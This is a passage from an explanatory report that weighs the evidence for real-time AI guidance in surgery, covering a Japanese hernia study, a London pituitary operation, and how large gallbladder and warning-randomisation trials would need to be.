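There is much less evidence on AI that guides the surgeon's own hands. In April 2024 Japan approved EUREKAα, software that colours loose connective tissue light blue on live surgical video. Surgeons separate organs and muscles along this tissue, where they can cut with little bleeding. *Intraoperative real-time recognition of dissectible layers by artificial intelligence* (Mita, Mineta and colleagues, 2026) describes the software's use in keyhole repair of groin hernias at one Japanese hospital.

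The hospital introduced the software in May 2025 and had used it in 54 operations by December. Mita and colleagues compared these with 454 operations performed without it since February 2020. They then matched 53 patients from each group on age, weight, illnesses and type of hernia.

| Result in the matched patients | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average operating time | 38.5 minutes | 49.2 minutes |
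| Spread of operating times (standard deviation) | 6.4 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Patients with complications | 2 | 2 |
| Average stay after surgery | 1.2 days | 1.1 days |

Operations with the software were 22% shorter, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The main concern is that one surgeon performed all the operations, and every operation with the software came after every operation without it. Matching patients by age and weight does not correct for the surgeon's five additional years of practice. Operating times also varied less with the software, which could be its effect but would also be expected as a surgeon and team settle into a routine. Mita and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

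The hospital could learn more by plotting the operating times it already has by month. A sudden drop in May 2025 would suggest that the software made the difference, rather than experience, which would more likely show as a steady decline since 2020. The surgeon could get stronger evidence by switching the colouring on for a random half of patients over the same months.

The study was also far too small to show whether the software prevents complications. Before matching, 7.9% of patients treated without the software had complications, most of which were minor collections of fluid. A study would need about 560 patients per group to detect a halving of that rate.

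It is also unclear how the software would save ten minutes. In an earlier test, it found only about half of the connective tissue that experts had marked. Mita and colleagues suggest that the colouring helped the surgeon tell the assistant where to point the camera. If so, the software worked mainly by giving the surgeon and assistant a shared picture, and its accuracy mattered less than one might think. But nobody measured where the surgeon looked, how the assistant moved the camera, or whether the colouring changed any cuts.

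### The brain operation in London

University College London (UCL) and its partner hospital trust, UCLH, announced in August 2026 that AI had supported a neurosurgeon in real time during live surgery, which they called a first. The operation took place in May, on an 11 mm tumour on the pituitary, a small gland at the base of the brain, according to The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind*. The software helped the team identify nearby nerves and blood vessels. It used the live video rather than scans taken before the operation, according to the hospital's account reported in Paone (2026), *UK hospital touts ‘first use’ of AI to support neurosurgeon*.

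The joint statement, reproduced by Human Progress, opens with the claim that this first use of AI "has protected the sight of a man having a brain tumour removed". It later credits the operation itself, which is the safer claim because the tumour could eventually have blinded him without surgery. But surgeons also remove such tumours successfully without AI, and one patient cannot show whether AI changed the result. The use was a first only in neurosurgery, since the Japanese surgeon had been using live AI guidance for hernias for a year.

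The operation was part of a clinical trial, and the trial's measurements will matter more than one successful operation. In a registered trial at the same hospital, summarised by Syfrah, trainees and nurses see the AI's analysis on tablets, but the lead surgeon does not. This is a cautious start, because the AI's mistakes are less likely to influence the surgeon. The trial may show whether nurses can prepare the next instrument sooner, but it can't show whether the AI improves the surgeon's decisions. Patient.info lists a target of 30 patients and a start date of June 2026, so the May operation may have been part of a different trial.

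### How large a gallbladder trial would have to be

The gallbladder studies described so far mostly tested whether software recognises anatomy. The 2022 study that ran such software during real operations deliberately kept it from influencing care. Ahmed and colleagues' review of research up to April 2025 lists one gallbladder system among tools for use during surgery, and that system comes from a study of how accurately a model judged the critical view. HYPE is the only randomised trial in that list.

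Bile duct injuries are so rare that a trial counting them would have to be very large. To detect a halving of the injury rate with an agent, researchers would need about 15,600 patients per group if the rate without it is 0.3%, and about 59,000 if it is 0.08%. A trial embedded in a registry, a database that already records operations and their results, could reach such numbers at modest cost. Sessler and Myles (2020) recommend this approach for important questions that conventional trials are too expensive to answer.

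Researchers could instead count how often surgeons achieve the critical view of safety. A trial with about 120 patients per group could detect whether an agent raised that share from 15% to 30%. But this measure alone would not show whether patients had fewer injuries. In the blood-pressure trials, less hypotension did not lead to fewer kidney injuries. The critical view is more directly connected to the injury it is meant to prevent, but a surgeon trying to achieve it could cause bleeding by dissecting longer in inflamed tissue. A small trial should therefore also record bleeding, operating time and bailout procedures, and a registry could track the injuries.

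### Telling a useless message from an unheard one

If a trial finds no benefit, a developer needs to know whether to make the agent louder or to stop it from speaking. TECTONICS could not settle this, partly because it compared all patients, including the great majority about whom the advisers sent no alert. A better design would randomise the message at the moment the agent wants to give it:

1. The agent runs in every operation and records each danger it detects.
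2. When it detects one, a computer randomly selects one of three responses. The agent stays silent, gives its normal message, or gives the message and repeats it until someone says "heard".
3. Reviewers watch the recording with the agent's voice removed. They judge whether the danger was real, whether the team already knew about it, and what the team did next.
4. The researchers compare complications among the three groups.

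Repeating a message until someone answers would be too disruptive for everyday use, but here it serves to guarantee that the message arrives. The results would point to the step that failed:

| What the researchers find | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| the normal message changes nothing, but the acknowledged one does | nobody heard the normal message |
| the team acknowledges a real danger and carries on | nobody believed the message |
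| the team already knew, or the danger was not real | the message was useless |
| the team changes what it does, but patients do no better | the action does not help |

Having to answer may make a surgeon think harder, so the acknowledged message is an imperfect test of hearing. If it works better than the normal message, a developer should try a clearer voice or a different channel before concluding that sound was the whole problem. A fourth group could receive the same message at an arbitrary moment to test the agent's timing, a comparison the *Socratic* trial lacked.

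Comparing only the patients in whom the agent detects a danger also removes the dilution. Suppose that the agent detects a danger in 5% of operations, that 10% of patients suffer the complication, and that the message halves this risk. A trial comparing silence with the normal message would need about 860 patients with a detected danger, which would take roughly 17,000 operations. A trial that compared all patients with and without the agent would need about 450,000. Sessler and Myles describe automated enrolment in real time, which would suit a trial in which the agent identifies the patients.

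Such a trial would withhold some warnings, so patients would have to agree to it before the anaesthetic. The ethics board in St. Louis waived consent for ACTFAST-3 because the risk was minimal, but it would be hard to argue that withholding a warning about the main bile duct carries minimal risk. Comparing warnings with silence is fair as long as nobody knows whether an agent's warnings do more good than harm. Once good evidence shows that the warnings are accurate, the researchers should stop withholding the most serious ones and compare two ways of giving them, such as by voice alone and by voice with an outline on the screen.

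This design would miss effects that build up over months. A surgeon who has heard forty false alarms, learned from the agent, or lost skill by relying on it will be affected by that in every operation, whichever response the computer selects. To measure these effects, researchers would have to assign whole hospitals to use the agent or do without it, and follow them for a year or more. They should also include night shifts. ACTFAST-3 usually ran from seven in the morning to four in the afternoon at a well-staffed teaching hospital, and King and colleagues suspect the service would have been more useful at night, when fewer people are available to notice a problem.
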